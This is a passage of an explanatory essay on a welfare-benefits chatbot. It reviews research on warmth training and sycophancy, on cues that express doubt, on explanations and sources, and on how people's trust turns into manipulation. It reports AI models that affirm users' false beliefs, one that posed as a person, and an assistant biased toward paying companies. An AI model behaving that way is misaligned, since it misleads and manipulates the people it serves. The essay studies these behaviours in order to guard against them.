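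OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would only partly help the benefits office. A claimant who hears a wrong "yes" may press thumbs-up straight away and regret it a month later, so it would be better to ask for her rating after the office has decided her claim. But a claimant who hears a wrong "no" may never learn of the mistake, so even a later rating may not reflect it.

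### Training on warm replies

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had donated and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals.

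They then fine-tuned five models on these replies: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama (8b and 70b), Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The original and warm versions of each model answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine.

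On plain questions, the warm models' error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe particular models and harder conditions. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so an extra 7 points is still a large increase.

In other tests, the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken opinion to each question. One example begins "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and then suggests that the Earth is flat.

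| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sadness made the gap 60% larger, while anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. Many people who contact a benefits office are worried about losing their homes, so a warm model might be least accurate for the claimants who most need correct answers.

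Ibrahim and colleagues say the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The warm models would have made some of those errors even if the user had offered no opinion, so not all of the errors were sycophantic. In the analysis behind the last row, the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. Subtracting that from 11.0 suggests that about 4 points come from the warm models' greater readiness to agree with users.

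The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the small Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A supplier that ran only those tests could honestly tell the office that warmth had done no damage. Maiya and colleagues reported little or no loss of general ability in the study of character training described earlier, but that doesn't rule out this kind of damage either.

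Asking for warmth in the system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training for it. But when users stated a wrong belief, the prompt still lowered Qwen's accuracy by up to 14 points and the larger Llama's by up to 12. An office could therefore cause some of the same harm by editing its prompt, without training a model.

### Is warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks, so the warm models might have lost accuracy because of the training rather than the warmth. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o, Qwen and the larger Llama on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in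 79% of the comparisons.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations does not always do harm, but weaker evidence that warmth caused the harm, because the cold replies also differed from the warm ones in other ways, such as being concise. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o with smaller adjustments than the warm one, which made the training less likely to disrupt what the model already did well.

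The researchers' claim became more cautious between the preprint and the published article. The preprint's title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), states the effect as fact, while the published article's title says that warmth training "can reduce accuracy". The preprint included the cold comparison for only two models.

Neither version of the study includes a model trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added this comparison in October 2026 in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set from the same source, made it about ten times larger, and used three models about the size of the smaller Llama. They fine-tuned one version of each model on warm rewrites and another on the unaltered replies.

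The two studies share question sets on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. On those sets, the three models' accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points, whether they were trained on the unaltered replies or the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions.

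This is a strong objection to blaming warmth in small models, but a weaker one in larger models. In the earlier study, the small Llama was the only model whose score fell on the standard test of broad knowledge, and the researchers didn't train a cold version of it. Small models may be easily damaged by any fine-tuning, while larger ones may lose accuracy mainly when trained on warm replies. Shi and colleagues trained no cold models, so their results can't explain why the cold versions of the larger models kept their accuracy. Neither team ran the best test, which would be to train a large model on the original, warm and cold versions of the same replies with identical settings.

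A second experiment by Shi and colleagues used 4,803 training examples that resembled the test questions more closely. Some models learned to be warm about everything, while others learned to be direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was mistaken, and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared, even for the models that were always warm. The warm Llama lost 1 point on mathematics and none on common misconceptions.

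However, the uniformly warm models still did badly on one test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says at other times. Uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. Of the models that varied their tone, one lost 8 points, one gained 20 and one lost 6. The test has only 125 questions, so some of this could be chance, but the uniformly warm version did worse every time. The experiment again lacked a version with no change of tone, this time among the better-matched examples. It gives stronger support to the paper's advice to vary the tone than to its statement that warmth "is not the root cause".

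Their results on emotion also differ from the earlier study's. They surrounded questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks and found no consistent sign that this hurt the warm models' performance more than the originals'. Most of the models became more honest and less sycophantic, though their medical reasoning usually got worse. These results are averaged over four emotions, so they don't directly contradict the earlier finding about sadness.

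How much a model loses by being warm therefore depends on the model, the training examples and whether it is warm about everything. But no experiment here has produced a model that is warm about everything and loses nothing.

### Where the link might come from

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and error might go together. First, models learn from text written by people, who often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone when they want to be kind. Training a model to use kind phrases may therefore make it less likely to contradict the user. Second, the people who rate replies may prefer a warm answer to a correct one when they can't have both.

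Either reason would mean that the link comes from the data, which developers can change. The researchers propose, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They also connect their result to a line of research indicating that training on people's preferences can make a model seem more helpful while making it less accurate. That research includes work by Williams and colleagues on manipulation and deception in models trained on user feedback.

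An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests the same. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for empathy, with extra terms for the length and quality of its replies. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. This was a single training run on one small model, so it shows only that a quality term isn't guaranteed to protect accuracy.

### Prompts that ask for accuracy

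Changing a system prompt is much easier than retraining a model, so the benefits office might tell the chatbot to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested such a prompt on eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. The accuracy prompt made all eight less sycophantic.

It also made seven of the eight significantly worse at giving validation when the user deserved it, and about half of the new failures were severe. A chatbot that treated every agreement as flattery would fail to tell a claimant that she had correctly spotted a mistake in the office's letter, or to offer a kind word to one who had just lost her job. In a smaller test on four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

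Asking a model for warmth only where it is appropriate has worked better than asking for it throughout, but not reliably. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Some of the fall may reflect chattier wording, because the scoring required a close match to the expected answer. With a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones, the model scored 75%. But it was less empathetic in counselling conversations with this selective prompt than with one that discouraged emotional language altogether. The general warmth instructions halved the small Llama model's score for medical reasoning but raised its score for mathematics from 39% to 65%.

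With results this inconsistent, the office can't assume a prompt that worked on one model will work on another. It should test each combination of prompt and model on its own eligibility questions.

### Rewarding trust safely

Those tests should include more than plain questions. The office can take cases that caseworkers have already decided and write each one in four ways: as a plain question, with a remark about being desperate, with a wrong guess at the answer, and with both. Plain questions alone would not show whether accuracy falls when the claimant sounds upset or guesses wrongly. The office should also include cases in which the claimant guesses correctly, because otherwise a chatbot that contradicted every guess would score well.

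If a supplier offers a warmer version, the office can ask to compare it with one trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. Without that comparison, neither the supplier nor the office can tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the tone or from the training data. If it comes from the data, a colder tone won't restore it.

User ratings are still worth collecting, because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, such as a confusing question or a rude reply. But they are a poor reward for the verdict on eligibility, because they would favour "yes" over "no" regardless of the eligibility rules.

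A safer approach is to treat accuracy as a condition that every new version must meet, instead of one term in a sum. In the invented example, requiring accuracy of at least 0.80 rules out putting all ten units into warmth. The highest rating allowed comes from putting five units into accuracy and five into warmth, which leaves accuracy at 0.80 and raises the rating from 0.60 to 0.725. The model becomes warmer but no more reliable, because developers who follow a rating will put every unit not needed to meet the minimum into warmth. If the office wants fewer wrong answers, it has to raise the minimum. A model trained this way could still fail the release rule on over-reliance, because a warmer tone may lead claimants to accept more of its remaining mistakes.

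## Helping users trust the right answers

A chatbot that meets a minimum standard for accuracy will still give some wrong answers. If the benefits chatbot is right 80% of the time, the office wants claimants to accept the right answers and question the rest. Making claimants more suspicious of every answer is easy, but it also leads them to reject right ones. It is better to show them which answers are doubtful, or to give them a reason and a way to find out.

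Suppose 100 claimants ask about rent support. The chatbot is right for 72 of the 80 who are employees, but for only 8 of the 20 who are self-employed. Claimants accept 80% of whatever it tells them. The office tries a general warning on every answer, which lowers acceptance to 60% throughout. It then tries a specific warning that appears only on answers about self-employment, which lowers acceptance of those answers to 20%. (All the numbers are invented, and the table rounds to whole people.)

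| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 59 of 80 (74%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (44%) |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |

With the specific warning, claimants accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the general warning. Nobody in the example can spot a mistake by reading the answer, so the whole improvement comes from the office knowing where its chatbot fails.

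### Wording that expresses doubt

Steyvers and his team found that phrases such as "I am not sure" help people most when they match the model's own confidence. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such phrases when they are unrelated to the model's confidence. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight, and everyone could use any other source.

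In two of the groups, half of the replies began by expressing doubt. One group saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose these replies at random, so the doubt was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

People in the first-person group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no doubtful wording (75% against 81%) and got more questions right (73% against 64%). The impersonal wording had weaker effects that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones:

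| Group and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt expressed | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, doubt expressed | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt expressed | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, doubt expressed | 83% | 52% |

The researchers placed the doubtful wording at random, but it still raised discrimination by about 5 points in the first-person group and 3.5 in the impersonal one. One reason may be that it led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, 23% said they had searched the internet themselves for plain replies and 34% for doubtful ones. People who look answers up will tend to keep the right ones and drop the wrong ones.

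But much of the gain could come from a general loss of trust. Expressing doubt in the first person cut the odds that people accepted an answer by about 30%, whether the answer was right or wrong. Acceptance of right answers fell by fewer percentage points because nearly everyone had been accepting them.

The wording undid only part of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who never saw its replies were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw replies that expressed no doubt. This AI was wrong half the time, so the result doesn't mean that people would generally do better alone. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale).

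People also rely more on an answer when its opening phrase sounds more certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every rate listed is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase. The gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may therefore reflect only four judgments.

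The 4% rate is far below any rate in the medical study, where people accepted about half of the wrong answers even when those answers began with doubt. The studies differed in several ways, but one likely reason is that the medical replies went on to give a full answer with details and links. A builder who tests a phrase by itself may therefore overestimate how cautious it will make people when it opens a long, fluent reply.

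### Stating the system's limits

An office could instead explain the chatbot's weaknesses before the conversation starts. The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues tested this kind of introduction with an image classifier rather than a chatbot. One group saw no example predictions beforehand. A second group saw cases in which the system was confident, a third saw cases in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the prediction.

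The group told about the system's limits took in the message, scoring 4.0 out of 5 on a check of this, while the other groups averaged 3.4. But the message had little effect on calibration. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The group told about the limits differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference.

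Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated the case-by-case trust ratings were, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance. For most of the measures, that performance differed from set to set, so someone who gave every set the same rating would still look better calibrated on some sets than on others. The evidence that introductions did little is therefore firmer than the evidence that people learned from the cases. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants the correct diagnoses.

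A warning about blurred photographs helps someone decide about a particular case only if she can see that the photograph is blurred. The benefits office could make its warnings easier to apply by showing each one when it is relevant. When a claimant mentions self-employment, the chatbot can tell her that it often gets such cases wrong and offer her a caseworker. The office would need enough test cases of each type to know that each warning is true, and would have to update the warnings when the model changes.

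### Why an explanation can win trust for a wrong answer

Many builders expect explanations to help people catch mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations together with links to sources. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight difficult two-option questions, each with a prepared reply from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Each reply gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

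| What the reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. A builder can therefore learn more from the differences between rows than from the absolute values.

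An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance rose more for right answers, but the difference was not significant.

The ratings help to show why explanations for wrong answers were so effective. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Participants found the justifications for wrong answers about as convincing as those for right ones, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. As in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model was justifying an answer already chosen, so a convincing explanation was little evidence that the answer was right.

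Explanations also left people feeling they had heard enough. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, but with an explanation this fell to 28%. A claimant who stops asking questions has fewer chances to mention a fact that would change the verdict.

### Mistakes that leave nothing to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which mistakes people miss in chain-of-thought explanations, where a model sets out its reasoning step by step. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In most cases the researchers had planted a mistake in the reasoning by removing an important step (omission), making one step conflict with another (contradiction),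 or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture or description (hallucination).

Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with a hallucination, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They reported an error in about 16% of the explanations that had no planted mistake.

The researchers then counted the people who missed a planted mistake and relied on the model, meaning they rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7.

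| Mistake in the reasoning | Missed it and relied, correct verdict | Missed it and relied, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 42% | 35% |
| Contradiction | 11% | 14% |
| Hallucination | 9% | 12% |

The figures for wrong verdicts are closer to over-reliance as defined here, because someone who overlooks a gap in the reasoning for a correct verdict still ends up with the right answer. Park and colleagues took the correct verdicts from a collection of moral judgments, which people can reasonably disagree with.

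These percentages come from the paper's appendix and conflict with its main text, which gives 27.5%, 14.5% and 13.0% for both verdicts combined. Each combined figure should fall between the two separate ones, but none does. Omissions are worst in both versions, but they could be anywhere from about twice to nearly four times as likely as contradictions to go unnoticed by someone who then relies on the model.

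An omission is hard to notice because everything the chatbot does say can be true. Suppose it tells a claimant that she qualifies because her rent and earnings are within the limits, but the scheme also has a limit on savings. She would notice the gap only if she already knew about that limit. Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models and found that omissions were the most common mistake.

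Confident wording made errors harder to find. Participants reported errors in 41% of confidently worded explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 50% of hedged ones. Their trust ratings hardly changed, so an office that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

A second model can look for omissions, but the result depends heavily on its instructions. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of mistake, it caught 79%. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. Telling the model to look specifically for missing premises raised the catch rate to 90%, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations too. A benefits office has a simpler option. Its rules list the conditions for each scheme, so an ordinary program can check that the reply covers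 them all.

### Sources and contradictions

In the Theta experiment, adding links made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which adding an explanation never did. When the reply had no explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a statistically significant difference between right and wrong answers (p = .002). When the reply had an explanation, the changes were smaller, about 2 points up and 6 points down. Links gave people something to compare the answer with, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources.

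However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time and gave Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had links but ignored them answered correctly 24% of the time. As with the optional verification button described earlier, people chose whether to click, so the difference between the two groups may overstate the benefit of reading a source.

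Links added about half a minute to the time users spent on each question that Theta answered wrongly without an explanation. Their presence alone can also increase trust, since some participants said that an answer with links seemed more credible. That was fairly safe in this experiment because the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But links would make a chatbot's answers seem just as credible if the pages didn't support them.

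Explanations offset some of the benefit. When a wrong answer already had links, adding an explanation raised its acceptance from 68% to 77%. People were also slightly less likely to click the links when there was an explanation, though this could be due to chance. The benefits chatbot may work better if it quotes the sentence of the rules that decides the case and links to that paragraph, rather than giving a long explanation with three general pages listed underneath. The experiment didn't test this, so the office would need to test it.

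The payslip request could also include a link to a page on the office's main website that lists the documents each scheme requires, which would let a claimant confirm that the request is normal. None of the studies in this section involved asking people to hand anything over, so they provide no evidence on how well this would work.

Some of the Theta replies also contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations were contradictory, and Kim and colleagues didn't plant them, so people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves,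 so the study can't show whether people would also reject a right answer with a contradictory explanation.

Builders should be careful about removing contradictions from a chatbot's replies, because software that edits a reply before the claimant sees it could delete the conflicting figure and leave the wrong verdict. When the software finds a contradiction, it should hold the reply back and send the case to a caseworker.

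### Training a model to be believed only when right

The measures so far mostly add something to a finished answer. Developers can also train a model so that its manner tells people how far to believe it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, did this with what they call listener-aware training:

1. A "speaker" model writes ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, expressing its confidence in words.
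2. Software compares each reply with the known answer and records whether it is right.
3. A "listener" model reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so that it has to judge mainly by how sure the reply sounds. It estimates how likely it would be to accept the reply, and an estimate above a set threshold counts as acceptance.
4. Software compares pairs of replies to the same question. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects are equally good. A right answer that it rejects is worse, and a wrong answer that it accepts is worst of all.
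5. Further training makes the speaker more likely to write the better reply in each pair and less likely to write the other.

A reward based on user ratings can favour a pleasing manner whether or not the answer is right. The reward used here rises when the speaker sounds sure of a right answer and falls when it sounds sure of a wrong one.

Suppose rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does k units. If the model has probability p of being right, sounding sure does an expected (1 − p)k units of harm, and sounding unsure does p units. The model should therefore sound sure only when

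p > k / (1 + k)

If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, the chatbot should sound sure whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful, the chatbot should sound sure only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right. LACIE uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much worse one is than another, so a developer can't simply enter the ratio of the two harms.

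To test the training's effect on people, the researchers had five annotators judge answers that Mistral-7B, the smallest of their three models, gave before and after training. They left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
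| Discrimination | 8 points | 40 points |

Users accepted far fewer wrong answers, and the drop is statistically significant, but the result comes from five people. Some of the drop may also have come from the model declining to answer, since it takes little judgment to reject a reply that says "I don't know". In a separate automated test, the share of questions it didn't answer rose from under 1% to about 25%. Such a reply is useful to a claimant only if it includes a way to reach someone who does know.

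The researchers also trained a version to prefer right answers without using a listener model. They then measured how often the listener model gave a right reply a higher chance of acceptance than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. The original Mistral model scored 0.54, the version trained only on correctness scored 0.58, and the listener-aware version scored 0.74. Training a model to be right more often therefore did little to make the way it answered a better sign of whether it was right.

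The trained model sometimes produced rude responses when its confidence was high. It gave the correct month for the attack on Pearl Harbor and explained its confidence with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this off-putting and leave adding politeness to the training for later work.

A supplier could adapt the method to rent support by using cases that caseworkers have already decided. But the listener in the method is a language model told to ignore what it knows, and it may not react as a claimant would, particularly one who badly wants to hear "yes". The office would still have to count how often real people accept right and wrong answers.

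### Adapting to how much the user trusts the system

People's trust also changes as they use a system, so they can trust the same reply too much at one time and too little at another. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people work through 30 problems with a simulated AI. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. For each problem, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

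The doctors' trust in the AI on one problem affected how much they relied on it on the next. In cases where they had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% the rest of the time.

The researchers then made the AI respond to these ratings. When trust was low, it gave reasons for its answer. When trust was high, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, or made the person pause before deciding. At best, the explanations cut inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved decision accuracy by 20%. The pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Each version had only 20 or 30 participants, so the best results are probably partly due to chance.

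An advantage of this approach is that the AI doesn't need to know which of its answers are wrong, because it tries to make people think harder when their trust is extreme. But reasons for an answer can also persuade a doubtful person to accept a mistake, as the Theta experiment showed. If the benefits chatbot is often wrong about self-employment, a self-employed claimant is right to doubt it, and it shouldn't try to change her mind. The office should offer supporting reasons only for types of question on which it has measured high accuracy.

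There are practical obstacles too. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which claimants won't do, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't estimate trust accurately enough from people's behaviour instead. Participants were also told the correct answer each time. A claimant with a single question gives the chatbot no history to adapt to.

The office can use part of the idea without measuring anyone's trust. The chatbot can tell every claimant what would change the verdict, for example, "This would be different if you had savings above the limit." That gives an over-trusting claimant something specific to check and guards against omissions.

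### When extra doubt is worth its cost

Some of these measures make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones, so the office needs to know when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a measure lowers acceptance of right answers by a percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by b points. If the chatbot is right with probability r, and accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the measure does more good than harm when

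k > [r / (1 − r)] × (a / b)

For a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, this becomes k > 4a / b. If a measure raises acceptance of both kinds of answer instead, it is worthwhile when k is *below* four times the ratio of the two increases. Applying this to the experiments gives a rough comparison:

| Measure | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Worthwhile when |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt, placed at random | −3.0 points | −8.4 points | k is above 1.4 |
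| Impersonal doubt, placed at random | −11.7 points | −15.2 points | k is above 3.1 |
| Explanation added to a bare answer | +11.0 points | +4.6 points | k is below 9.6 |
| Sources added to a bare answer | +6.2 points | −10.0 points | always |
| Explanation added to an answer with sources | +6.5 points | +8.7 points | k is below 3.0 |
| Listener-aware training | −2.7 points | −34.7 points | k is above 0.3 |

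The studies used different people and questions, and in most of them half of the answers were wrong, so the office shouldn't treat these thresholds as precise. They do show why lowering trust in all answers is a poor fit for a chatbot that gives four right answers for every wrong one. Even a small drop in how often users accept right answers affects many people. For the same reason, an explanation can be worth including even if it increases over-reliance, as long as the increase stays within the office's limit.

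The value of k also depends on the verdict. It is high for a "no", because a claimant who wrongly accepts one can lose months of support, while one who wrongly rejects it only wastes an application. For a "yes", the consequences are closer to the reverse.

The office should therefore attach most of its warnings, and the offer of a caseworker's review, to "no" answers. Adding the same warnings to every "yes" could discourage people who are entitled to help.

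## When earning trust becomes manipulation

An office that knows which wording leads claimants to question a "no" also knows which wording leads them to accept it. It can use this knowledge to help them judge an answer or to stop them judging it. Manipulation here means getting someone to believe or do something in a way that bypasses her own judgment of the reasons for it. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but a designer can get a long way by asking three questions about each cue or request:

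- Does it carry information about what the claimant has to decide?
- Would it still work if the office explained it to her?
- Whose interest does her decision serve?

### Does the cue carry information?

A cue carries information about an answer if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or less often. The effect on the odds that the answer is right is

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

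If the benefits chatbot is right 80% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Suppose the office marks some answers "checked by a caseworker", and the mark appears on half of the right answers but only one in twenty of the wrong ones. The mark is then 10 times as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so a marked answer has odds of 40 to 1, or a 98% chance of being right. An unmarked answer has a 68% chance. A cheerful greeting appears on every answer, right or wrong, so the chance stays at 80%, and claimants who accept more answers because of the greeting are not responding to evidence.

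In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted otherwise, even if the two are correlated. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because developers with large budgets can afford both. But if somebody made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails.

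This definition leads to a test of whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system really is, and measure trust again. The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

The office could adapt this test to its payslip request, using volunteers and made-up payslips. It would tell some volunteers that it deletes files after a month, and others that it keeps them for six years. Suppose 70% of the first group upload and 50% of the second. If a friendlier request changes those figures to 76% and 74%, people have almost stopped responding to how long the office keeps their files, which should matter to them. The office should reject that wording, even though uploads rose in both groups.

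Eligibility answers are harder to test this way. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an advisor's record had no detectable effect on people who never learned the right answers. A first-time claimant might therefore trust a less accurate chatbot almost as much. Most of her trust would be unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's standard, even if the designer had done nothing wrong.

They describe a possible remedy they call extrinsic trust, which rests on evaluating the system rather than understanding how it reasons. If outside auditors tested the chatbot every few months and the office displayed its latest error rate, a worse chatbot would show a higher rate, and claimants could take that into account. The test cases would have to resemble real claims, and claimants would have to trust the auditors.

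### Would it survive an explanation?

One test for manipulation is whether a feature would still work if the chatbot stated its purpose. Saying "I'm listing your rent and earnings so that you can correct me" would do no harm, but saying "I asked about your weekend because people are more willing to send payslips after a chat" would probably ruin the chat. The study in which a language model posed as a person for a week before recommending an app clearly fails this test, because the friendship depended on something participants didn't know.

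Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, point out that people form emotional bonds with AI systems even when they know they are dealing with a machine. So a designer can't conclude that a cue is harmless just because it still works on people who know about it.

An honest explanation can also give people good reasons not to comply. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that openness about data use, limitations and error rates could lower people's trust in a chatbot, because that trust depends partly on not knowing these things. The explanation has worked as it should if a claimant learns who can read her payslips and decides not to upload them.

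The office can test a cue by explaining it to a random half of the volunteers and comparing how the two halves behave. It should also ask those who heard the explanation whether they think the cue is a fair way to treat people.

### Whose interest does the decision serve?

Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her. It is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access to her. It may be very good at booking holidays, so she can't detect this bias from its competence. They argue that trust is justified only if both the assistant and its developers are competent and aligned with the user's values and interests.

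A benefits office can have mixed motives too. A claimant gains from uploading payslips that her claim needs, but if the office already has a record of her earnings and wants the payslips for another department, she takes a risk for no benefit.

Serving her interest doesn't excuse deceiving her. If the office invented a deadline to get her to upload her payslips promptly, she might get her money sooner. But she would have acted on a false reason, and she would have grounds to doubt the next deadline, which might be real.

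Applied to the benefits chatbot, the questions give these answers:

| Design choice | Carries information? | Survives an explanation? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the facts behind a verdict | Yes | Yes | The claimant |
| Naming the caseworker who will read the payslips | Yes, if it is true | Yes | Both |
| Stating a real deadline | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Inventing a deadline | No, it misleads | No | The office, and sometimes the claimant |
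| Small talk just before the payslip request | No | Probably not | Mainly the office |
| A kind sentence with bad news | No | Yes | The claimant |
| Making her feel guilty for leaving the chat | No | Probably not | The office |

The kind sentence shows that a cue can be uninformative without being manipulative. It makes a refusal easier to read, and nobody includes it to change what the claimant does next. But if tests showed that it made people accept more wrong refusals, the office would have to move it away from the verdict or drop it, because it could no longer call the effect an accident.

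### Should designers aim for trust at all?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the proper aim is trustworthiness, not more trust. Mitja Kara similarly writes that when AI designers ask how to make people want to trust a system, trust becomes "a UX problem" (user experience), and they stop asking whether anyone should trust it. On this view, the office should make its chatbot accurate, handle files properly, and accept whatever level of trust results.

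The best reply is that a trustworthy service doesn't help people who avoid it. Manzini and colleagues, who share much of O'Neill's outlook, warn that distrust could widen inequality if AI assistants become a route to services such as healthcare or government benefits. Distrust may be especially common among older people and in communities that new technology has harmed. An office that ignored trust could end up with an excellent chatbot that its poorest claimants won't use.

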